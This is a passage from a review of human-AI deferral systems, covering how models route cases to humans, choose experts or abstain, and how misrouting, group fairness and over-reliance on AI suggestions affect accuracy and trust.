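With B at 1 and ε at 0.03, the system loses at most 0.03 of an error per case. The bound holds for any penalty for escalating or abstaining, and for any *proper* loss, meaning one whose average is lowest when a forecaster states the true probabilities.

The comparison is with the best router that sees only the model's prediction. The best visible rule can do better because it also uses the image. Peale and colleagues show that when the choice is between answering and escalating, treating all cases in a group alike adds an average loss per case of at most half the average distance between each case's reducible loss and the group's mean. If half the cases in a group have a reducible loss of 0 and the other half 0.2, the limit is 0.05 per case. The same problem of mixed groups limits a calibrated rejector.

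#### A stronger party by assumption

The main theorem assumes that the human, as the stronger party, knows the true probability of every answer and so is never worse than the model. The system then only has to decide whether the improvement justifies deferring. A real moderator or radiologist may well be worse than the model on some cases.

An extension covers weaker experts whose loss is a known function of the label probabilities, such as a person whose answer is a random draw from the answers annotators would give. Suppose 70% of annotators would say yes to an unclear image, and the system scores answers against one annotator picked at random. A model that says yes is right 70% of the time, while one human drawn from the same annotators is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Escalating to that person would make the result worse, and even a large panel's majority vote would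 only match the model.

#### Results

On synthetic data with known label probabilities, the method clearly outperformed routing by total uncertainty. Peale and colleagues then tested it on three real datasets. CIFAR-10H has at least 47 human labels per image. SNLI has five labels for each pair of sentences, and each label marks whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. ChaosNLI has 100 labels per pair for a similar task.

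The method beat the total-uncertainty rule on these datasets when the model was poorly calibrated, but calibrating the model removed most of this advantage. The model also tended to do badly on the images and sentences that were unclear to people, so both rules escalated much the same cases. Peale and colleagues suspect that this overlap comes from how they trained the models or grouped the inputs, since the datasets vary a good deal in how unclear their cases are. For an organisation with a well-calibrated model, these results give little reason to pay for extra labels just to decide between answering and escalating.

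The option to abstain had a clearer benefit. On SNLI, with an escalation penalty of 0.05 and abstention penalties from 0.1 to 0.8, choosing among answering, escalating and abstaining gave a lower overall loss than choosing only between answering and escalating or only between answering and abstaining. On the other datasets, the three-way choice did better than the two-way rules or about as well. A router trained directly to predict the reducible loss sometimes did better than the decomposition when the loss stayed fixed, but it got worse when the loss changed and the router wasn't retrained.

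In these experiments, the spread of human labels served as the "stronger party". No individual person answered an escalated case, so the results do not show how well the method would work with real experts.

### Choosing an expert for the remaining answers

If several people are available, the system also has to choose one. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) does this without training a rejector. The method puts the model's possible answers into a conformal set. The model decides if the set contains one answer, but if it contains several, the case goes to the expert with the best record of telling those answers apart.

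For example, a photograph might produce the set "cat or dog". The system goes through each expert's past answers, keeps only the images where the expert's answer and the true answer were each cat or dog, and calculates the expert's accuracy on them. Bary and colleagues call this figure *segregativity*. An expert who is right on 85% of all images but 97% of this subset would get the case ahead of one who is right on 95% of all images but 90% of the subset.

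The measure leaves out wrong answers outside the set. Suppose an expert sees 100 cats and dogs, calls 40 of them deer and gets 58 of the other 60 right. Her segregativity is 97%, although she was right on only 58 of the 100. A system could avoid this by requiring her to choose from the set, as some earlier conformal systems do. On a yes-or-no question, any set with two answers contains every possible answer, so the rule picks the expert with the highest overall accuracy.

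Bary and colleagues compared their method with learned deferral on CIFAR-10H and on HAM10000, the skin-lesion collection, where they used nine synthetic experts. The learned system in this table is Verma and colleagues' method with a pretrained classifier. All the figures come from one of the three networks that Bary and colleagues tested.

| | Accuracy, CIFAR-10H | Share deferred | Accuracy, HAM10000 | Share deferred |
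|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 91.68% | 0% | 81.15% | 0% |
| Best expert alone | 98.95% | 100% | 80.58% | 100% |
| Learned deferral | 99.62% | 100% | 89.15% | 15% |
| Training-free deferral | 99.22% | 49% | 89.58% | 39% |

Both systems beat the best single party on both datasets. On CIFAR-10H, the training-free method used 1,500 answers per expert, compared with 50,000 for learned deferral. On HAM10000, it used 840, compared with 8,000. The headline saving of 91.3% comes from another CIFAR-10H test, in which learned deferral without a pretrained classifier needed at least 17,196 answers per expert to reliably beat the training-free method. With a pretrained classifier, it needed at least 11,407, which reduces the saving to about 87%.

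On HAM10000, training-free deferral saves collecting 7,160 answers from each of nine experts, or 64,440 in all, but it then defers 24 more cases in every 100 than the learned system. After about 270,000 cases, the extra expert reads would outnumber the answers saved. Bary and colleagues attribute the extra deferrals to their classifier being weaker than the learned system's, which was trained for longer.

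The method assumes that an expert is equally good at all images of the same class. Bary and colleagues point out that learned deferral can pick up finer differences, such as how well a moderator understands a particular dialect. Their experiments did little to test the assumption, because the experts' answers for the CIFAR-10 training images contained no finer differences to learn. The researchers generated those answers from how often each person confused one class with another overall. The rule also defers whenever the model is uncertain, without checking whether the chosen expert would do better on that case, although the researchers tuned the size of the sets for the accuracy of the whole system.

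### A default, a second answer or a third reader

Some ways of handling this ambiguity need no new method. For example, the model and the human might each be 80% accurate on 100 ambiguous yes-or-no cases, with nothing visible to distinguish the cases where one of them is better.

A fixed default gives 80 right answers. Defaulting to the model takes no human time, while defaulting to the human takes 100 reads. A system can also let the other party override the default only when that party is certain, which keeps most of the protection of a fixed choice.

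Asking both parties doesn't raise the total by itself. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64 cases and both are wrong on 4. They disagree on the other 32, and each is right on 16 of those, so the total is still 80 whichever party the system follows. This is the limit on combining two bare yes-or-no answers discussed earlier with regard to private information. But asking both identifies the disputed cases. Where the two agree, they are right on 64 of 68 cases, or 94%.

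Now let a third reader, who is 90% accurate on the disputed cases, decide those 32. She gets 28.8 of them right on average, for a total of 92.8. In general, if both parties are 80% accurate:

total right = 80 + disputed cases × (third reader's accuracy − 0.5)

The number of disputes depends on how far the model's and the human's errors overlap.

| Errors of the model and the human | Disputed cases | Right when they agree | Total right with third reader | Human reads |
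|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 32 | 94% | 92.8 | 132 |
| Partly shared | 16 | 86% | 86.4 | 116 |
| Identical | 0 | 80% | 80 | 100 |

If the model and the human make identical errors, they never disagree and the third reader never sees a case. The 100 human reads then don't improve on the model's answers, and people may trust the unanimous answers more than they should.

The extra human work needed for each additional right answer depends on who was deciding before. If a human already reads every case, the system adds only 32 reads, or 2.5 for each additional right answer. If the model had been deciding alone, all 132 reads are new, or about ten for each of the 12.8 additional right answers. The arrangement is then worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth more than about ten reads. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes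 Decision Support* takes a similar approach, deriving break-even thresholds for human review from the cost of a review and the human's error rate.

The third reader's 90% is also optimistic, because disputed cases tend to be difficult. If she is right on only 60% of them, the total is 83.2 for the same 132 reads. A third reader who is no better than the first two, but whose errors are independent of theirs, would bring the total to 89.6.

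Before hiring a third reader, an organisation can cheaply estimate how much one could help. It can give the model and the human the same sample of 100 cases and count their disagreements, which doesn't require the true answers. If they disagree on only five, even a perfect third reader would add just 2.5 right answers per 100 cases.

When more than one expert is available, the system can vary how many it consults. Verma and colleagues use conformal prediction to choose a group of experts for each deferred case, based on each expert's estimated accuracy. They argue that consulting a single expert makes sense when each consultation has its own fee. If the main drawback of deferring is the delay, a system can message several experts at once and wait little longer than it would for one. That reasoning suits an online panel better than a hospital, where every extra read takes a radiologist away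 from another patient.

### Matching the response to the ambiguity

The three kinds of ambiguity described at the start call for different responses.

| Response | Near ties | Private information | Visible but unlearned differences | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed default | Loses almost nothing | Matches the best visible rule if the default is better on average | Loses the whole gap wherever the default is worse | None if the model is the default |
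| Conformal rejector with abstention | Abstains where either party would do | Can mark doubtful cases but not resolve them | Avoids some misrouting while data are scarce | Unanswered cases, and calibration cases with both parties' answers |
| Both parties, with a third reader for disputes | Helps if errors differ | Helps most if the third reader can learn the hidden fact | Helps, and produces training data | Up to 132 reads per 100 cases in the example |
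| Uncertainty decomposition | Helps if both parties are weak because the case is unclear | May treat a case as unclear when the human could resolve it | Cannot find cases where the human is worse | Several labels per input |
| Training-free choice of expert | Little to gain from the choice | Does not detect it | Finds strengths that differ between answers, but not within one | 840 to 1,500 answers per expert in the tests |

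When the model and the human are about equally capable, the best option is usually the one that uses the fewest resources. A conformal rejector will often return both in this case, and if the system then abstains, it gives up an answer that either could have supplied. Abstaining is worthwhile only if both are wrong too often for their answers to be useful.

Uncertainty decomposition is particularly unreliable when someone has private information. If the annotators saw only the patient's record, their disagreements reflect what the record leaves unclear. A doctor who can talk to the patient may know the answer, yet the system would abstain instead of asking her. Nalisnick and colleagues favour combining answers in such cases, which avoids this problem if the doctor also shares the missing fact or a third reader settles disagreements.

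If the difference in capability is visible but the rejector has not yet learned it, the system may need to ask both the model and the human only temporarily, because each case adds to the paired records the rejector lacks. Detecting a five-point gap takes about 780 cases, as calculated earlier, but on yes-or-no questions a third reader would have to judge only the 195 or so on which the model and the human disagree. If she is right on 90% of those, her mistakes shrink the apparent gap to four points, and detecting it takes about 1,220 cases, of which she would judge about 305.

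The same records help show which kind of ambiguity the system faces. If the rejector returns "both" less often as records accumulate, the difference in capability could be learned from more data. If it keeps returning "both" for the same type of case, the cause is probably a near tie or private information. Alur and colleagues devised a test that can help distinguish these two causes by swapping an expert's predictions between matching cases.

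## How does unreliable routing affect trust and human judgement?

People who work with a deferral system have to trust the model, the human, and the rejector that chooses between them. The model and the human can both deserve trust when the rejector does not. In the three-region example from the first section, the model and the human are each right on 86% of cases, and good routing raises that to 89%. A rejector that wrongly sent region A to the human and region C to the model would misroute three-quarters of all cases but still be right on 83%, so few people would guess the extent of the misrouting from its accuracy.

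Jain and colleagues take their standard for healthy trust from a 2004 paper by John Lee and Katrina See, who defined *appropriate reliance* as trust that matches what a system can do. People over-rely on a rejector when they trust it too much and treat every case it leaves with the model as safe. They under-rely on it when they trust it too little and recheck all those cases, which uses up the human time that deferral was meant to save.

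People's trust in a system is a poor guide to how well it works. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants who were more comfortable delegating to AI tended to finish a work session more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68). Their comfort did not correlate significantly with the result's validity or completeness. The reported significance levels imply only about 20 participants, so the study could have missed a modest link between comfort and quality.

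Researchers seldom measure trust in the rejector itself. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed people on how far they would trust an AI agent, a human worker and a human-AI team with the same activity. Trust in the team is the closest of these to trust in the rejector, but someone could trust a team because both members are good, without any view on how they divide the work.

### Why misrouting goes unnoticed

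A confidence threshold sends a case to a human only when the model's confidence is low. The human may correct the model's errors in those cases, but no one reviews the errors it makes with high confidence. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, the threshold raised overall accuracy but left more than half of the AI's errors, about 125, without human review.

A case wrongly sent to the human is also hard to spot, because her answer is recorded but the model's usually isn't. If she gets it wrong, the error looks like an ordinary human mistake, and nobody learns that the model would have been right.

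Counting deferrals does not reveal the problem either. Li and colleagues point out that two AI agents can involve people equally often while following completely different strategies. In the maze game described earlier, the weakest model, Command R, gave the move to the person about 60% to 65% of the time, whether or not the person was closer to the target. Judged by the number of handovers, it looks more cooperative than the stronger models, which involved the person mainly when the person was closer.

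### Groups that a good average hides

Suppose a rejector defers 20% of cases to a doctor in each of two groups of patients, and the model would be right on 70% of the deferred cases in each group. In the larger group, which makes up 90% of patients, the doctor is right on 90% of the deferred cases. In the smaller group, she is right on only 60%. Deferral raises accuracy by 4 percentage points for the larger group and lowers it by 2 points for the smaller one. Overall accuracy rises by 3.4 points, so an auditor who checked only the average would conclude that deferral had succeeded.

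The harm is also slow to show up in the data. The smaller group's deferred cases are only 2% of all cases. If exactly one party is right on a quarter of them, detecting a ten-point gap takes about 190 of the group's deferred cases, as calculated earlier, so the clinic would have to process about 9,500 patients.

Madras and colleagues argued that if a doctor is biased against a group, a less biased model should defer fewer of that group's cases. They measured unfairness by comparing the errors of the whole system, including the human's decisions, across two groups:

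unfairness = ½ × (difference in false positive rates + difference in false negative rates)

Training then minimised a weighted sum of the system's errors and this quantity. Tests of the method used records of criminal defendants to predict who would reoffend on bail, and health insurance records to predict who had serious illnesses. When the simulated decision-maker was strongly biased, the rejector learned to defer at different rates for the two groups, which offset some of the bias.

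In another test, Madras and colleagues made the decision-maker unreliable by reversing 30% of its answers for one subgroup (younger defendants in one dataset, men in the other). Learning to defer sent this subgroup's cases to the decision-maker less often than a rule that considered only the model's uncertainty. In these tests, the most accurate deferral systems also had the highest accuracy for their worst-served subgroup.

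All the decision-makers were trained classifiers. In the bail data, the simulated judge had an artificial advantage because it was given data on which defendants would go on to commit a violent offence, which reveals part of the outcome it had to predict. The method also requires data on who belongs to which group and how accurate the human is for each group.

As a side effect of the remedy, patients in the group that doctors serve badly will see a doctor less often. Equal deferral rates are therefore not a test of fairness. In the two-group example, the rates are equal but the smaller group is worse off, and it would do better if the rejector deferred none of that group's cases.

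### What a deferral message does

Most of the methods described so far assume that people answer a deferred case as they would alone. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Each of 198 people recruited online looked at 80 photographs that a rejector had deferred, shown with varying information, and judged whether each contained an animal. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half.

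| What participants saw with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| A message that the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from the averages Bondi and colleagues published. The researchers suggest that the deferral message helped because people concentrated harder after inferring that the photograph was difficult, but they did not record how long people took.

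Seeing the AI's prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had misclassified. Without seeing the prediction, people agreed with the model on 69.6% of the photographs it got right and 44.9% of those it got wrong, so a wrong prediction could mislead more people than a correct one could help. People also followed the prediction more often when they were unsure.

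At those rates, showing the prediction is worthwhile only if the model is right on more than about 63% of the deferred cases, since 8.7 / (5.1 + 8.7) = 0.63. The model was right on 57.7% of all the photographs that the rejector deferred. The better a rejector is at picking out cases where the model is weak, the more likely the model's prediction is to mislead the person who receives those cases.

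Bondi and colleagues doubt that their exact results would carry over to other tasks or to experts, although two Serengeti specialists who took the same test also did better with the deferral message. The rejector deferred only about 1% of photographs, so a 3.5-point improvement on those raises the whole system's accuracy by less than 0.04 points. The effect would matter more in a system that deferred a third of its cases.

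In an experiment with 196 participants, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated tasks to them, whether or not they knew it had done so. They attribute both effects to higher *self-efficacy*, a person's belief that she can do the task. Bondi and colleagues gave everyone deferred cases and varied the message, so the two experiments measured different things. Higher self-efficacy is useful when the cases suit the person, but it could make her less likely to seek help if a rejector sends her cases where she is weak.

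#### Choosing the display along with the route

If a person's accuracy depends on what she sees, the competence gap does too. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, build this into the deferral rule. Write h(x, s) for the human's chance of being right on case x when the system shows her display s, such as a confidence score or a warning. If the system adopts her answer unchanged, the optimal rule becomes:

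defer when the highest h(x, s) over all displays, minus m(x), is above c

For example, suppose a model is right on 74% of one type of case, while a doctor is right on 70% when she sees only the scan and 78% when she also sees the patient's earlier scans. A rejector trained on records of doctors who saw only the scan would leave these cases with the model. It would be better to defer them to the doctor and show her the earlier scans, if the four-point gain is worth her time.

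The method learns from past interactions how the final answer and the correct answer vary with the case and the display. It then chooses the route, the display and a way of combining the two answers. An organisation can change how much weight the method gives to human time without retraining it. In three settings, including one with recorded interactions between radiologists and an AI, the method matched or beat the alternatives tested. It needs records that cover the displays it might choose, which worsens the shortage of human data described earlier.

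Such work is still unusual. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works on systems that adapt to people. Only 10 modelled any uncertainty about the human, and only 11 observed people beyond a single episode.

### When people decide what to delegate

An organisation that distrusts its rejector could let the human do the routing. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) compared human routing with routing by the model. Participants chose one of ten labels for each of 100 photographs. One group could pass any photograph to an image-recognition model. For another group, the researchers worked out what would have happened if the model had handed them every photograph where its confidence was below the average human accuracy.

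| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Humans alone | 71.7% |
| Humans, who may delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI, which may delegate to humans | 87.0% |

People who could delegate were still less accurate than the AI alone. In a second experiment, the researchers asked 453 people to rate how certain they were of each answer on a scale from 1 to 4. They told one group to delegate every photograph with a certainty rating below 4, and for another group they delegated those photographs automatically. The share of photographs delegated rose from 13% to about 34% in both groups. Accuracy rose from 74.8% to 76.7% with the advice and 77.5% with the automatic rule. Neither result was significantly different from the accuracy of the AI alone.

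The participants were willing to use the AI and delegated the photographs they thought were hardest, but they had trouble judging difficulty. Their average certainty closely followed actual difficulty on photographs that at least 70% of people got right, but it had no clear relation to difficulty on harder ones, so people delegated those almost at random. Fügener and colleagues call the missing skill *metaknowledge*, or knowing what one knows.

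Participants' certainty did contain some information about their accuracy. When they kept a photograph, they were right 43% of the time at certainty 1 and 87% at certainty 4. The researchers suggest that some participants may also have claimed to be certain to stop the system from delegating automatically. Even so, certainty failed as a guide on the difficult photographs, where a routing decision matters most.

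Feedback did not help in a later experiment with 289 people, half of whom saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after each photograph. Those who saw the answers delegated 12.4% of photographs, compared with 12.0% for the others, and were no more accurate. The participants were online workers sorting everyday images. Specialists might know their limits better, though Fügener and colleagues cite research in which trained experts had weaker metaknowledge than novices.

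In a newer experiment, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people delegated less when they were more confident in themselves and more when they believed the AI was accurate. Each belief had an effect after controlling for the other, and the belief about the AI had the larger one. Someone deciding whether to delegate is thus estimating the competence gap much as a rejector does, and an error in either belief can send the case to the wrong party.

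### Help that passes on the model's mistakes

In many systems, the model helps the human with the cases she receives. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* compared unassisted raters with raters who had one of two kinds of help. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash divided the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

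Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the suggested answers and 64.5% with the divided task. But on items Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the suggested answers, and on items Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the divided task. On items the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the suggested answers and 11.5 points with the divided task.

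Raters rarely used the alternatives. When the model's top answer was wrong but a correct one was on the list, raters who picked from the list chose the correct one only 11% of the time on the deception tasks and 16% on the chatbot preference tasks. When the task was divided into smaller questions, Gemini answered 96% of them on the cultural knowledge test, so most raters were checking its work. On plans that would have made a household robot do something unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% and 84.9%.

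These comparisons are observational, because the researchers ran each condition as a separate study and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. Each kind of help came from only one model, so the effect of the method cannot be separated from that of the model. Part of the harm was avoidable. Suggested answers lowered accuracy on factual questions by 26.3 points, and the model that produced them could not search the web.

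#### Why copying leaves less for routing to gain

Copying reduces the share of cases where exactly one party is right, which are the only cases where routing matters. Suppose a person copies the model's answer on a share k of cases, without regard to who is right. Then:

her accuracy = (1 − k) × her own accuracy + k × the model's accuracy

cases where only she is right = (1 − k) × the original share

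When a person copies some of the model's answers, the share of cases where only she is right and the share where only the model is right shrink by the same factor. Suppose she is right on 70% of cases and the model on 80%, with only her right on 10% and only the model right on 20%. If she copies half of the model's answers, her accuracy rises to 75%, but the accuracy of a hindsight oracle, which picks a correct answer whenever either of them has one, falls from 90% to 85%. If she copies them all, she reaches 80%, and routing makes no difference because their answers are identical. A manager who tracked only her accuracy would see it improve and miss the decline in what routing could achieve.

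The published rates from the oversight study show the same pattern:

| Model and humans | Only humans right | Only model right | Human accuracy | Hindsight oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, unassisted humans | 12.7% | 15.5% | 62.5% | 78.0% |
| Sonnet, humans with suggested answers | 7.1% | 10.7% | 61.7% | 72.4% |
| Gemini, unassisted humans | 13.2% | 14.2% | 62.5% | 76.6% |
| Gemini, humans with divided task | 8.0% | 6.9% | 64.5% | 71.4% |

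With the divided task, people became more accurate than Gemini, but the most that routing could gain over the better of the two fell from 13.2 points to 6.9. Suggested answers did worse than random copying would have, removing 44% of the cases where only the humans were right and 31% of those where only Sonnet was right.

Routing did not recover the accuracy that raters lost when they saw wrong suggested answers. The routing rule kept the model's answer unless an individual rater was more confident. This removed most of the benefit of assistance on items the model got right, since the rule usually chose the model there. On items the model got wrong, the combined system was 7.2 points less accurate with suggested answers than with unassisted raters. With the divided task it was 1.7 points less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters on the divided task also reported higher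 confidence, so the rule chose them more often. This kind of help can therefore distort both the human's answer and the confidence rating that the rejector uses.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues looked for a kind of help that people would not over-rely on. They gave separate groups of raters different parts of the AI fact-checker's output: its search results, quotations it selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. They counted a group as over-relying if it was less accurate than unassisted raters on sentences the AI had judged wrongly. The results below cover the 280 low-confidence sentences that the system sent to people.

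Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right on 86% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, while unassisted raters were right on 71.3%. They did significantly worse than unassisted raters on sentences the AI had judged incorrectly, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Showing an argument for each of two opposing verdicts neither helped nor misled raters, perhaps because they ignored so much text.

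Only the combination of search results and quotations improved overall accuracy. Raters who saw both were right on 79.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly. Where the AI was wrong, they were right on 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. A quotation from a reliable website can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. This matters more after routing, because the AI was wrong on about 40% of the sentences that reached people.

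Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition to get enough ratings for majority votes, and opened it to all previous participants. The combined system then reached 91.3% accuracy, up from 89.3% with unassisted raters in the first round. Some of that gain probably came from practice, as they acknowledge.

A further round supports this explanation. Individual raters without help were now right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round, and evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate than giving them no help. So the best display for a beginner can be useless or harmful for the same person some weeks later, and a rejector that relies on their early record will underestimate their accuracy.

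### Who answers for a misrouted case

When a model defers a case to a doctor and she gets it wrong, the error is hers, but she did not choose to take the case. If the model wrongly keeps a case, she never sees it. *Task delegation from AI to humans* (Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues, 2023) analyses such arrangements with principal-agent theory, which economists use when one party assigns work to another and cannot fully observe how it is done. Based on earlier literature and interviews, they conclude that delegation from AI to humans creates new tensions and needs safeguards beyond the theory's usual ones.

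Giving a human formal responsibility for everything would not solve this. *Augmented cognition requires a psychologically sound human role*, which draws on a European project on electricity grids, railways and air traffic, argues that people are not suited to monitoring an AI or bearing responsibility for its recommendations. It proposes that they take an active part in the work instead. Deferral gives them an active part only in the cases they receive. Fügener and colleagues also note that people lose some control when the AI decides what to delegate.

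The organisation chooses the threshold, the training records and the relative weight of each kind of error. It is also the only party that can compare the model and the human across all cases. These are good reasons to hold it responsible for the routing, and to hold the doctor responsible only for her judgement on the cases she was given.

The experiments support telling the person who receives a case that the model deferred, and showing her the evidence but not the model's verdict. General information about the model's weaknesses may also help. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) describes research in which people who learned where an AI tends to make errors understood it more accurately, and their teams performed better.

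An auditor needs to know how accurate the model and the humans each are on every group of cases, including the cases the model kept. Reviewing a random sample of kept cases can provide this, but the reviewers have to be better than the people who normally receive deferred cases. On the sentences that Jain and colleagues' AI kept, the AI was right 92.4% of the time and the majority vote of human raters was right 82.2% of the time. If the same raters reviewed 100 of those sentences, they would correctly disagree with the AI at most eight times and wrongly disagree at least ten times.
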